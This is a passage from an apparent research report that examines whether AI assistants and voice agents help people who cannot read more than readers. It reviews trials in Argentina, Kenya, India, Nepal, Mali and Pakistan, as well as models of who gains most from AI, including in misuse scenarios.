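The length of the task also affects who gains more in this example, because each additional practical step reduces non-readers' gain by more than readers'. With only two practical steps, non-readers would gain 20 points and readers 17. With three, non-readers would gain 10 and readers 12.

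*Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, reaches a related result with a more elaborate model of biological attacks. It compares a few powerful actors with many weak ones and does not deal specifically with AI. When an attack takes many steps, the perpetrator is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. For the non-readers in the invented example, getting information is the hardest step without AI but the easiest with it, so further improvements in the answers would hardly help them.

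The example also shows how much each reply to the non-reader view would reduce the gain. If radio and neighbours already gave non-readers a 0.4 chance at the information step, AI would multiply their chance of success by 2.25 instead of nine, and their gain would fall to 3.1 points. If poor speech recognition meant that AI raised the chance only from 0.1 to 0.4, the gain would be 1.9 points.

The assumption that steps are independent probably understates how much non-readers gain compared with readers. Someone who manages one practical step is likely to be better than average at the next. In the extreme case, the same half of non-readers and the same 70% of readers would pass all four practical steps. Non-readers would then gain 40 points and readers about 25, so non-readers would gain more by both measures. Most tasks must fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

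So far AI has helped only with information. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that it might also make knowledge easier to learn and help pass on tacit skills, which would improve the practical steps. Who gains most then depends on whether AI adds to people's existing skill or makes up for the lack of it.

| Effect of AI on the four practical steps | Non-readers with AI | Gain in points | Readers with AI | Gain in points |
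|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.0 | 22.8% | 8.4 |
| Adds 0.1 to each chance in both groups | 11.7% | 11.0 | 38.9% | 24.5 |
| Brings each chance to 0.8 in both groups | 36.9% | 36.2 | 38.9% | 24.5 |

When both groups improve by the same amount at each practical step, readers extend their lead in points because they had a better chance of completing the rest of the chain. When AI brings everyone to the same level at those steps, non-readers gain more in both ratio and points, and almost catch up with readers. A system that did the practical work itself would come close to this second case. One that only gave good advice could produce any of the results in the table, and might not improve the practical steps for some people.

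### The facts in dispute

People who agree on a measure of uplift could still disagree about the following questions.

- **What can non-readers find out without AI?** The more they already learn from other people, radio and recorded phone lines, the smaller their uplift. The answer will differ between common questions and rare or embarrassing ones.
- **How well do voice agents understand them, and how well do they understand the answers?** Even excellent advice produces no uplift if the system mishears the question or the listener cannot follow the reply.
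- **Does AI help with the practical steps, and whom does it help more?** A levelling effect on those steps would favour non-readers. Complementarity would favour people who already have some skill.
- **What is the skill floor made of?** It could consist of reading, years of schooling, technical training, practice with AI or some combination. Practice with AI may take months to acquire, while schooling takes years.
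- **Which non-readers actually reach AI?** The Center for Global Development suggests working out what proportion of users have inexpensive handsets, and how much use comes through smartphone apps as opposed to voice or text messages. It expects that wealthier people with computers or costlier phones account for a large share of access in low-income countries. If so, average uplift among current users would reveal little about the poorest people.
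- **How long after trained people do untrained people become capable of serious harm, and how many in each group would try?** A gap of several years would make expert studies a useful warning. If the gap is only a few months, companies would have little time to act on it, and the numbers in each group who want to cause harm would matter more.

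## Whether AI helps less educated people more

In a 2025 experiment in Argentina, AI helped less educated adults more than better educated ones on a written business task, and closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between them. But everyone in the less educated group had at least finished high school, and the task required reading. In a trial among Kenyan business owners, by contrast, strong performers appeared to gain from AI advice, while weak performers did worse with it.

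Most other evidence compares strong and weak performers in the same job, who usually have similar schooling. It can show that AI helps weaker performers more (a levelling effect) or stronger ones more (complementarity), but neither result necessarily applies to people who never went to school.

### The Argentine experiment

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, believe they were the first to compare education groups on the same task. Employers tend to hire people with similar qualifications for similar jobs, so a trial inside one company can rarely make this comparison. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 from survey panels in late 2025. Participants had to work online on a personal computer, which excluded slightly more of the less educated.

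The less educated group had 520 people. Almost two-thirds had only a high-school diploma, and the rest had completed less than half of a course at a university or technical institute. The 654 people in the more educated group had completed more than half of such a course, and most had finished it.

Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. The email described a problem and came with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to work out the cause, suggest a solution and write a reply. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. The researchers told the control group to use no outside sources, a stricter rule than in most misuse studies, which allow internet search. About 13% of the control group seem to have used AI anyway.

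A language model graded the replies, with two-thirds of the marks for content and one-third for writing. Two students marked a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their scores matched the model's closely.

AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group. The gap between the groups fell from 0.548 to 0.139, which is small enough to be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

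For example, in one part of the task, finding the root cause of the problem, AI raised the success rate from 49.5% to 84.1% in the less educated group and from 64.7% to 88.1% in the more educated group. The less educated gained more in percentage points (35 compared with 23) and by ratio (1.7 compared with 1.4). But AI removed about two-thirds of the failures in both groups. The less educated gained more mainly because more of them failed without AI, so the result does not mean that AI worked better for them.

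The scoring may also have made the gap look slightly smaller than it was, because replies could not score above ten. With AI, 21% of the more educated and 13% of the less educated scored at least 9.75. Cruces and colleagues point out that scores with AI still varied widely, so this cap is unlikely to explain most of the narrowing.

### What people did with the assistant

The chat logs help explain why the gap narrowed. People in both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task. Most asked the assistant to draft the reply. About 70% of the less educated copied its text in full, compared with 60% of the more educated.

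More educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions on how to reason about the problem. They were also more likely to deliberately divide the work over several messages (22% compared with 14%). People who did these things scored higher, but they chose to work this way, so the habits may not have caused the higher scores. The assistant's draft was usually good enough that people could get most of the benefit just by asking for it.

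Right after the task, everyone answered questions about it without AI. Less educated participants who had been given the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. More educated participants gained 0.071, which could be due to chance. Using AI did not make either group worse at explaining the problem, but among people who had used it, the more educated still scored 0.200 standard deviations higher. The questions were about the same case only minutes later, so the results provide little evidence about lasting skills.

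Among people who had relied heavily on the assistant, the slower and faster halves handed in equally good replies. On follow-up questions answered without it, the slower half scored 0.732 and the faster half 0.065. People chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious to begin with. Still, the result is a reason for caution about tasks that people do away from the AI, where they have to remember and understand what it told them.

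### Mixed results from work

Early workplace studies mostly found that AI narrowed the gap between less and more skilled workers. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024) called this an "inverse skill-bias", in contrast to earlier digital technologies that had increased inequality.

Cruces and colleagues summarise the best-known examples of AI helping weaker performers more. Noy and Zhang gave some of 444 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks, and the weaker performers improved more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Novice and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues an hour, while the most experienced agents' performance hardly changed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting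 Group and found that weaker performers improved by 43% and stronger ones by 17%.

Even the weaker performers in these studies had met their employers' standards. A below-average management consultant is far more like an above-average one than like an adult who never went to school.

Other studies found that AI helped more skilled or experienced people more. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced developers gained most, with little sign of a benefit for those early in their careers. Roldán-Monés found that AI helped the stronger debaters more in a university debating competition. But *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments in online retail, found little evidence that the effect depended on a seller's size or experience.

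*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of this kind. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap between workers, and three, which covered investment analysis, debating and running a business, found that AI widened it. The count suggests that AI tends to narrow the gap, but it gives each study equal weight and mixes very different jobs.

### The Kenyan entrepreneurs

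The business study is the most relevant to this question because it took place in a poorer country and measured what people achieved in real life. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food outlets and internet cafés. A randomly chosen half could send written questions over WhatsApp to an assistant built on GPT-4. It replied with three to five suggestions, and users could ask for more detail on any of them. The control group received links to business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used.

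The researchers then surveyed both groups four times over about two months and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single measure of performance. They found no clear effect on average. As planned, they also compared entrepreneurs whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial with those whose businesses had performed below it.

According to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, the assistant made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half do more than 15% better. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues give P values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the loss is better established.

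The two halves asked the assistant similar numbers of questions about similar subjects and received similar advice. The researchers also trained a program to predict from the wording of the questions whether someone was a strong or weak performer, and it did no better than chance.

Weaker and stronger performers acted on different advice. In the weaker half, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised this by about 12 percentage points. A discount lowers revenue unless it brings in enough extra customers. Stronger performers were more likely to mention the assistant and to describe changes that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

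Otis and colleagues conclude that the strong performers were better at picking useful suggestions out of a mixed list. This is plausible, but it rests on an exploratory analysis of what people wrote about their businesses, so it is less certain than the difference in performance. The follow-up was also short, and some discounts and advertisements might have paid off after it ended.

The weak performers came from a well-educated sample, in which 53% had completed college, another 37% had started it, and only about 64 people had never attended. The researchers divided the sample by past business performance, not schooling, so the trial cannot show whether less educated owners did worse. Judging business advice also takes experience, and the median participant was 26 and had been in business for a year. A trader who cannot read but has run a stall for 20 years might see sooner than a recent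 graduate that a price cut would fail.

The assistant in Argentina required less from its users than the one in Kenya. It had nearly everything it needed, and people could submit its draft unchanged. The Kenyan assistant had only what the owner had typed, and the owner had to choose among its suggestions and carry them out.

### A model of who gains

Benzell and Myers offer a more general explanation. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and being bad at one reduces the benefit of being good at the other. Workers hand a task to AI only if the AI does it better than they do. The effect on inequality depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker, and on whether people good at one task also tend to be good at the other.

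In the simplest version, a worker's output is the square root of one skill multiplied by the other. In the invented example below, the weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks and the stronger worker has 9 at both. AI can do only the first task.

| AI's skill at the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
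| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits, so the gap shrinks. Once the AI is better than both workers, they both use it, and the stronger worker's advantage at the second task becomes more valuable. The gap ends up larger than it was without AI. The ratio between the workers, however, falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there.

Benzell and Myers suggest that most experiments so far have found levelling because the AI was better than the weakest workers but not the best, and because mental skills tend to be correlated (at about 0.7 for mathematical and verbal skill). If they are right, better models could widen the gap between workers instead of narrowing it. Cruces and colleagues likewise warn that their result is specific to one generation of AI. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are now far behind the leading models, so neither the Argentine nor the Kenyan result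 is a safe guide to the effects of late-2026 models.

The outcome changes if people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other. Suppose the first task is finding written information and the second is manual work. A mechanic who cannot read has skills of 1 and 9, for an output of 3. A graduate with little practical experience has skills of 9 and 4, for an output of 6. An AI with a skill of 9 at finding information would raise the mechanic's output to 9 and leave the graduate's at 6.

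Such people may be fairly common. In the studies that Benzell and Myers review, the correlation between cognitive and manual skills ranges from about −0.4 to 0.1. This supports the view that non-readers could gain most on jobs that combine written information with manual work they already know. It does not support that view for manual work that is new to them, such as laboratory technique. The correlations also come from broad working populations, which may include few people who never attended school, so they could differ among non-readers.

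The model also shows why evidence from a single employer can mislead. If everyone at a company is about equally productive, anyone who is better than a colleague at one of two tasks must be worse at the other. Skills can therefore be negatively correlated within the company even though they are positively correlated in the wider population, and the same AI could widen gaps within the company while narrowing them in the population, or the reverse.

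The model assumes that people use AI only when it is better than they are, which would mean that nobody loses by having it. This assumption does not fit the Kenyan trial. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that some experiments have found losses, and suggest that the users misjudged the technology. Any estimate of uplift among non-readers has to allow for the same mistake, because non-readers may have fewer ways to check an answer.

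### What a narrow sample can hide

Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant overall effect of AI, but AI could still have helped some participants more than others. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences only in the cell culture task, because too few people had completed the more advanced tasks. They found no evidence that the effect of AI depended on nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90) or prior biology experience (P = 0.27). A P value of 0.90 means that if AI helped everyone equally, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 90% of the time.

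In the control group, people with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed, and their estimated advantage was almost as large in the group with AI. So there is no sign that AI made up for weaker reasoning, but the tests were exploratory and too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in that advantage between the groups.

Comparing uplift between two halves of a sample is much harder than measuring it in the whole sample. Each half contains fewer people, and both estimates have errors, so the margin of error for the difference is about twice the margin for the whole sample. In the cell culture task, AI raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, with a margin of roughly 15 points either way. For the difference between two equal halves, the margin would be about 30 points, so the trial would probably have missed a 20-point difference in uplift.

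The participants were also too similar. About 84% scored in the bottom third of the biology experience scale, so the test provided little evidence about people with a lot of experience. Reading ability and schooling were not among the characteristics tested, and a test of schooling would have had the same problem because most participants were undergraduates.

If AI's benefit increased by two percentage points for each year of schooling a person has missed, it would be only six points larger for a high-school graduate with 12 years of schooling than for an undergraduate with 15, a difference far too small for this trial to detect. It would be 30 points larger for someone who never attended school than for the undergraduate. A trial with a wider range of schooling could therefore measure the pattern equally well with far fewer participants. It would need only a sixteenth as many if years of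 schooling had a standard deviation of four instead of one.

A trial of students, however large, cannot detect a minimum skill level needed to benefit from AI if all the students are above it. For example, if AI advice were useless to people with less than six years of schooling, a trial in which everyone had at least 12 would not show this.

### Extending the results to non-readers

No known trial in a low-income country has reported how the effect of a language model varies with schooling or literacy. Several trials under way include people who might have little of either.

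The largest trial, described in AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), is in Tanzania. Researchers randomly assigned 3,000 business owners and aspiring entrepreneurs to recorded lessons, a spoken AI assistant from Viamo, both or neither. People joined through an automated phone survey, so they did not have to read. The final survey will record education, but the researchers plan to use it only to adjust their estimates, and the one subgroup comparison they specify is by gender. They could still report results by schooling, but the trial is too small to measure such differences precisely. Results will be available in 2027, according to *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI to Enhance Financial Literacy*, a page from IPA, the research organisation running the survey.

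BIGD's *Bridging the AI Divide* describes another Tanzanian trial, which tests voice-based AI among women, and mentions literacy as one of the barriers they face. J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a pilot in Pakistan of an adviser, usable without reading, for women's small businesses. The pilot will have 200 participants in four groups of 50, so it can detect only effects larger than about half a standard deviation. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) registers a trial among entrepreneurs in Kampala that may show whether the Kenyan pattern occurs elsewhere.

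Until results from such trials are available, any estimate for non-readers has to be extrapolated from people with much more schooling. The Argentine experiment shows how wrong such an estimate can be. If we assume its two groups averaged 12 and 15 years of schooling, a straight line through their results would predict that someone with no schooling gains 2.9 standard deviations from AI and ends up ahead of the more educated group working without it. But a non-reader with nobody to help would have gained nothing, because they could not have read the boss's email or typed a question to the assistant.

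A voice agent could remove those two obstacles by reading the email aloud and writing down the reply. Most Argentine users only had to ask for a draft, so a non-reader who could explain the problem might get one nearly as good. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to narrow the gap somewhat for non-readers too, on tasks where its answer is the finished product and the user can explain the request. The size of the gain is unknown and can't be estimated from the Argentine figures.

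There is less reason to expect AI to narrow the gap between more and less educated users when they have to choose among its suggestions and carry them out. Even the mostly college-educated owners in Kenya could lose money by following the wrong advice. Non-readers might do worse, or their experience might protect them in a trade they know well. Misuse that involves practical work is closer to the Kenyan case than to the Argentine one, because the user still has to act on even a good written answer, and few non-readers would have relevant experience to help them judge it.

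## What voice services have achieved among people with little schooling

Most people with little schooling can learn to use a phone service by voice, and in some trials farmers changed how they worked after listening to recorded advice. Much less is known about voice agents, because companies and charities have mostly published counts of calls and messages. A few trials have compared people with more and less schooling on the same voice service, but it is still unclear whether non-readers gain more than readers.

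A voice service can fail because people cannot operate it, learn nothing from it, or do not act on what they hear. A service that avoids one of these problems can still have another. For example, farmers can answer every call and learn nothing, or follow a recommendation without learning the reason for it.

### Operating the service

Around 2009, several research teams tested ways for people who read poorly to use services on a basic phone. Their experiments help show where callers get stuck, but they are a poor guide to how well current systems understand speech, because speech recognition for most languages at the time could handle only a few single words.

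Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, asked 58 adults from slums in Bangalore to each send 400 rupees to a sibling through one of three versions of a mobile banking service. At best, these adults could write their names, read isolated words and do simple sums. None of the 20 people who used the text version finished. Of the 18 who used the voice version, 13 finished, as did all 20 who used a version that combined drawings and recorded instructions.

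The volunteers at Los Alamos went back to text when they disliked talking to a model. None of these adults could have done that, but more than a quarter of them still did not finish using voice alone. Those who finished by voice took about five minutes and needed four prompts from the experimenter, compared with 13 minutes and 14 prompts for the group with drawings. Someone alone with a phone would get no prompts, so all of these completion rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The group with drawings also watched a video about mobile banking, while the voice group only heard an explanation, which may account for part of the difference between the groups.

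Some of the people who gave up on the voice version had not understood what mobile banking was. Others did not know the banking terms, since most had never had an account. A few mistook the recording for a person and kept telling it that they could not understand. All seven people who had used a voice service before succeeded, compared with six of the 11 who had not.

A voice agent could explain a term or respond to a confused caller, so it should prevent some of these failures. It could also introduce new ones, such as mishearing the caller. Callers in Bangalore did not face that problem because a researcher listened to each of them and played the right recording.

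In a second experiment by the same team, 13 health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat, in western India, used a phone to report patients' symptoms. They made errors in more than 4% of entries when they typed them into a form or a text message, and in about 0.5% when they dictated them to a human operator. All 13 could read, which is a reason not to assume that conversation mainly helps people who cannot.

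Pressing keys can be easier than speaking to a machine. In *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) tested an advice line called Avaaj Otalo with 45 farmers in Gujarat, nearly three-quarters of whom had less than an eighth-grade education. Farmers who pressed keys completed 74% of their tasks, compared with 61% for those who spoke single-word commands. Many of those using speech found it unnatural to speak in single words, and they had trouble recovering from recognition errors. The completion rate with speech was 67% when the system made no recognition errors and 42% when it made at least one.

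In *Speech vs. touch-tone*, Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues found the opposite among community health workers in Pakistan, who did clearly better with speech than with key presses, whether or not they read well. Recognition accuracy does not explain the difference, since slides by Patel and colleagues comparing the two studies put it at 93% in Pakistan and 94% in Gujarat. However, the health workers had received training and the farmers had not.

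Training plausibly explains at least part of the difference. Vashistha and Raza (2021) report in *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* that the Pakistani service performed well once a person had shown the health workers how to use it. Their review also describes a study in which speech and key presses did about equally well and familiarity with technology mattered more than literacy. Key presses later became the standard for phone services in poorer countries.

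People can also teach themselves to use a voice service if they enjoy it. Vashistha and Raza describe Polly, a phone service that let callers record a message, distort their voice and send the result to friends. In 2011, researchers gave its number to 32 people who read poorly, and within three weeks it had more than 2,000 users. After a relaunch in Pakistan in 2012, it attracted 165,000 people in a year, mainly young men with little education. About 34,000 of them listened to job advertisements the researchers had added. With practice, callers answered the menus faster and made fewer mistakes.

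Most users stopped using Polly within days, once the novelty had worn off. But its spread suggests that a trial testing people on their first call will underestimate what they could do after a few weeks if they had a reason to keep calling, whether entertainment, as with Polly, or something they badly wanted to know.

### Learning and acting on recorded advice

Trials of farming advice provide the best evidence on whether people learn from voice services and act on what they learn. FAO's *From advice to action* (2026) describes one in southern Mali, with 451 farming households in 80 villages. Over six weeks, a phone line offered farmers in some villages seven recorded lessons in Bambara on subjects such as composting, mulching and pest control. These farmers adopted 0.53 more of the recommended practices than the control group, an increase of 23%, which implies that the control group used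 about 2.3 of them.

The lessons increased farmers' awareness of the practices by 16% and their confidence by 97%. The two scales may not be comparable, but if confidence rose much more than awareness, that would be dangerous with a service that was sometimes wrong. FAO notes that adoption also depended on labour, technical knowledge and access to planting materials, none of which a phone call can fully supply. It gives no separate results for farmers who could not read.

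Voice did worse in a 2018 trial in Nepal. In *Getting the message out*, Giulivi, Harou and colleagues compared four ways of telling maize farmers when to apply fertiliser. They selected 900 farmers with access to both a radio and a smartphone from 60 cooperatives. The voice group received three automated calls of one to two minutes each, telling them to apply urea twice, first when the plants had six full leaves and again when they had ten.

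| Source of advice | Farmers reached, out of 150 | Change in test score (points) | Change in share following the urea advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice messages | 140 | −3.4 | +2 |
| Radio | 135 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Smartphone app | 106 | +8.8 | +5.9 |
| In-person training | 105 | +8.5 | +10.2 |

The changes are relative to a control group that scored 35% on the test and in which 3% of farmers followed the urea advice. Only the results for the app and the training are statistically significant. "Reached" means that a farmer answered the first call (or, in the radio group, a call reminding them to tune in) or came to the meeting where staff gave the training or handed out the app.

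Voice messages reached the most farmers but had no detectable effect on what they knew. The data make a gain in test scores as large as the app's very unlikely. The estimate for adoption is less conclusive, because its margin of error is about 6.5 points either way and includes an effect as large as the app's.

The Malian farmers had seven lessons and the Nepalese farmers had three short calls, which may explain the different results. The advice in Nepal was also hard to convey in sound alone, because farmers had to recognise a fully formed leaf and count leaves on several plants. The app showed this in drawings, could read its text aloud and let farmers consult it again in the field, so its success does not show that text works better than voice. As in Bangalore, people did best with both pictures and sound, although the farmers with the app had also met the project's staff.

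The largest of these trials tested Avaaj Otalo, the advice line that Patel and colleagues had tried out in Gujarat. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, followed 1,200 cotton-farming households for two years. They gave 800 of them free access to the line, and half of those also received in-person training once a year. Farmers could record a question and later hear an agronomist's recorded answer, and they received a weekly message about weather, pests and crops. The farmers averaged about four years of schooling, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers*.

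This service was closer to a voice agent than the ones in Mali and Nepal because farmers could ask their own questions. Nearly 90% of the farmers with access called at least once, and 40% asked a question. On average they spent almost seven hours using the service. Their trust in phone-based advice rose from close to zero to more than six on a ten-point scale.

The effects on farming were much smaller than those on trust. Access to the line raised an index of recommended cotton inputs, such as seeds and pesticides, by 0.13 standard deviations and raised farmers' scores on a knowledge test by 3%. Neither result remains statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers found no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits, but farmers' own reports of their yields vary so much that the trial could have missed a real gain.

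An earlier draft, Cole and Fernando's *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice* (2016), reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin and, among farmers who received reminders, by 8.6% for cotton. The published version does not repeat these claims, but Giulivi and colleagues still cite the draft as evidence that phone advice raises yields. Farmers valued nine months of the service at about $2, but it cost about $7 to provide.

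Help from other people reduces the uplift from a voice service only if the help is good, and the advice that people with little schooling in this trial could get elsewhere was often poor. Fewer than 6% of Indian farmers reported getting information from government advisers, so many relied on the shops that sold them pesticide. In *The Value of Advice*, an early paper on the same trial, Cole and Fernando (2012) describe an audit of 36 such shops nearby. The shops' advice rarely fitted the farmer's problem, and they often recommended products that no longer worked against the main pests.

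### Voice agents

Call counts show that people found a voice agent and thought it worth using. They do not show whether its answers were right or whether callers did anything differently afterwards. Measuring a change in what callers did would require a comparison with similar people who did not have the service.

Viamo's Ask Viamo Anything, which lets people ask a language model questions by phone, has some of the largest usage counts. The company began testing it in Zambia in 2023. *Why Simple Voice Technology Still Matters for Digital Inclusion* (2025), a guest article on ICTworks by a Viamo vice president, reports that 40,000 callers had asked more than a million questions by late 2025. That average of at least 25 questions per caller is good evidence that many of them could use the service, though a few enthusiasts may account for much of the total. The article does not give the share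 of callers who could read.

The same article describes a woman in Rwanda who had just become a grandmother and asked a similar service how often her daughter should breastfeed the newborn. When asked whom she would have turned to before, she answered, "No one, only God." If many callers have nobody else to ask, the uplift from a correct answer could be large. But this is one anecdote from a company that sells such services, and a trial would be needed to find out how typical she is.

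The charity GiveDirectly offered 832 people in rural Rwanda a version of ChatGPT on WhatsApp, alongside cash grants, but the service worked better for those who could type. They sent 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, often late at night, about subjects such as sick children, market prices and family conflicts. According to GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, voice notes were the natural choice for people who read poorly, but the voice function was slow and unreliable. GiveDirectly plans to test later whether adding a chatbot makes its grants more effective.

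*Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo) describes how the startup Farm Vaidya built a voice agent for Telugu-speaking farmers in India, with advice from the research institute IFPRI. Open-source speech recognition had error rates of 50% or more because of dialect, slang and background noise. Farm Vaidya's staff went from village to village and collected more than 5,000 local terms missing from existing datasets. The agent also sometimes recommended wrong doses or failed to ask an essential question, so the company restricted its sources to university and government advice and had it question farmers before answering.

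In field trials, farmers talked to the agent in Telugu and Tamil for more than 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. A dozen farmers in Cole and Fernando's trial together spent roughly that long on their advice line. Babu and Ramadugo, who is the company's chief executive, write that the agent can help farmers make timely decisions and ultimately raise their incomes, but they report no measurements of either.

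*FormBharo* gives a more precise estimate of how much accuracy is lost when an agent mishears. Its developers had five Hindi-speaking women record prepared answers to an enrolment form. Some recordings had background noise, some were made far from the microphone, and in others the women spoke unusually fast or slowly. The developers combined the recordings into 960 simulated calls and measured how many form fields the agent filled in correctly.

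The six best language models got more than 99% of the fields right when they were given perfect transcripts. With transcripts from speech recognition, they got between 84% and 93% right, except for one combination of model and transcription system that got 59%. A typical system therefore got about one field in ten wrong, and a wrong village or phone number could keep a woman from receiving the help she had called to enrol for.

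Live calls could go better than the simulated ones, because the agent can ask again when an answer is clearly invalid, whereas the simulated callers' answers were fixed. They could also go worse, because real callers hesitate and correct themselves. The non-profit ARMMAN is now piloting the agent with low-income mothers in rural Maharashtra, and the results should show which effect is larger.

Even a voice agent that understands everything may not suit the place where people need it. *Why Voice-Only Interfaces Are Failing Small Businesses in LMICs* (Vota, 2026) describes a study in which seven small and medium-sized businesses in Nairobi each used an assistant called Dukawalla for two weeks. Users could record sales by speaking, but they found this awkward while customers were waiting, and some customers asked why the seller was announcing what they had bought. The assistant failed when a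 neighbour was speaking French nearby. It also failed to recognise "bob" as shillings and could not tell whether "one fifty" was a price or a time.

Better systems can learn slang and cope with people who switch between languages, so Vota goes too far in concluding that no amount of technical sophistication can overcome these problems. Vota is right about the customers, though, because better speech recognition won't make a conversation private in a busy shop. Seven businesses are too few to show how common any of these problems are.

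Two large trials are measuring how FarmerChat, an AI advice app from Digital Green, affects farmers. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) covers about 3,000 farmers in 600 Kenyan villages. Farmers in half of the villages get the app, and the trial is due to end in March 2027. The second trial, which the AEA RCT Registry (2026) records under the title *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers more than 2,600 households in 317 villages and runs until January 2028. The registry lists both trials as ongoing and shows no results for either.

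The trials may still leave the question about non-readers open. In Ethiopia, farmers can type, speak or send pictures, so an average effect will combine people who used the app in different ways. The researchers are also training government farm advisers to use the app, and in a third of the villages they encourage the advisers to introduce it to farmers. A farmer who cannot read could benefit through an adviser without speaking to the app. The Ethiopian team plans to examine whether the app reaches women and people in remote areas, but neither trial's public registration lists a comparison by literacy or schooling.

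### Readers and non-readers on the same service

Whether non-readers gain more than readers from voice depends first on what it replaces. If it replaces a written service, they almost certainly do. In Bangalore, voice raised the completion rate from zero to 72% among people who could barely read. A group in which more than 28% of people could already finish using text could not gain as many percentage points, and most readers would probably pass 28% after a little practice.

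The evidence does not show that people with less schooling benefit more when the alternative is no service. Sherwani and colleagues found in Pakistan that literacy made a significant difference to how successfully people used a service, whether they spoke or pressed keys. Vashistha and Raza's account of later services contains no example of poor readers doing better than good readers.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that schooling makes a large difference when people have to speak commands to a service and almost none when they press keys. According to Patel and colleagues' slides, farmers with at least an eighth-grade education completed 81% of their tasks when they used speech and 73% when they pressed keys. If the speech and keypad groups had the same mix of schooling, which the researchers tried to ensure, the overall rates imply that less educated farmers completed about 54% with speech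 and 74% with keys. However, only about a dozen of the farmers had reached eighth grade, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Patel and colleagues suspected that less educated people had more trouble recovering from recognition errors. If so, better speech recognition would help them more than it helped others, and a current voice agent might narrow the gap that the 2009 system opened. It would have to work equally well in the languages and accents of people with little schooling, which was not the case in GiveDirectly's pilot.

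People who can operate a service may still choose not to use it. Cole and Fernando reported in 2012 that farmers with more education used the advice line more in the first months of the Gujarat trial. They called this evidence of a digital divide because it appeared in a fairly uniform group of farmers, with a service designed for people who cannot read.

However, the line's effects on farming did not vary with education. Less educated farmers used the service less but changed their practices about as much, so each call may have helped them more. The comparison, which relied on a phone survey of about 800 households, may also have been too imprecise to detect a difference.

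In the Nepal trial, one result favoured disadvantaged users. Voice messages raised test scores by about six points among the poorest quarter of farmers and lowered them by about six among the rest, a difference of nearly 12 points. A phone call about fertiliser is unlikely to make anyone know less, so chance probably explains part of this. Women, who are less likely than men to be able to read in much of South Asia, did about eight points worse than men with the same messages.

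Wealth and gender are poor proxies for literacy. About 22% of the Nepalese sample had no education. Giulivi and colleagues could have compared these people with the rest, but only about 30 of them would have been in the voice group, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

Schooling may matter most for how much farmers learn from a voice service. Cole and Fernando's early results showed no improvement in the average farmer's knowledge, but some evidence that educated farmers had learned from the service. Farmers seemed willing to follow advice without understanding why it was correct. That may be enough for a farmer with one pest and one recommended pesticide. But a farmer who learned the reason for the advice may be able to adapt it when a different pest appears the next year, while one who did not will have to call again.

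## What literacy affects besides reading

Voice interfaces remove the need to read, but people who missed school may also lack other things that make advice useful. During India's Green Revolution, farmers with a primary education profited far more from new seeds than farmers with no schooling. Adults who read poorly have got lost in picture-only menus. Some AI models have also given worse answers to users described as less educated.

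Better models could remove much of the disadvantage that comes from awkward interfaces and poor answers, but they could do less to help someone remember the advice, carry it out and judge whether it worked. Most non-readers live with somebody who reads, so they are less cut off than you would expect from the literacy figures and may have less to gain from voice.

### Schooling and new methods

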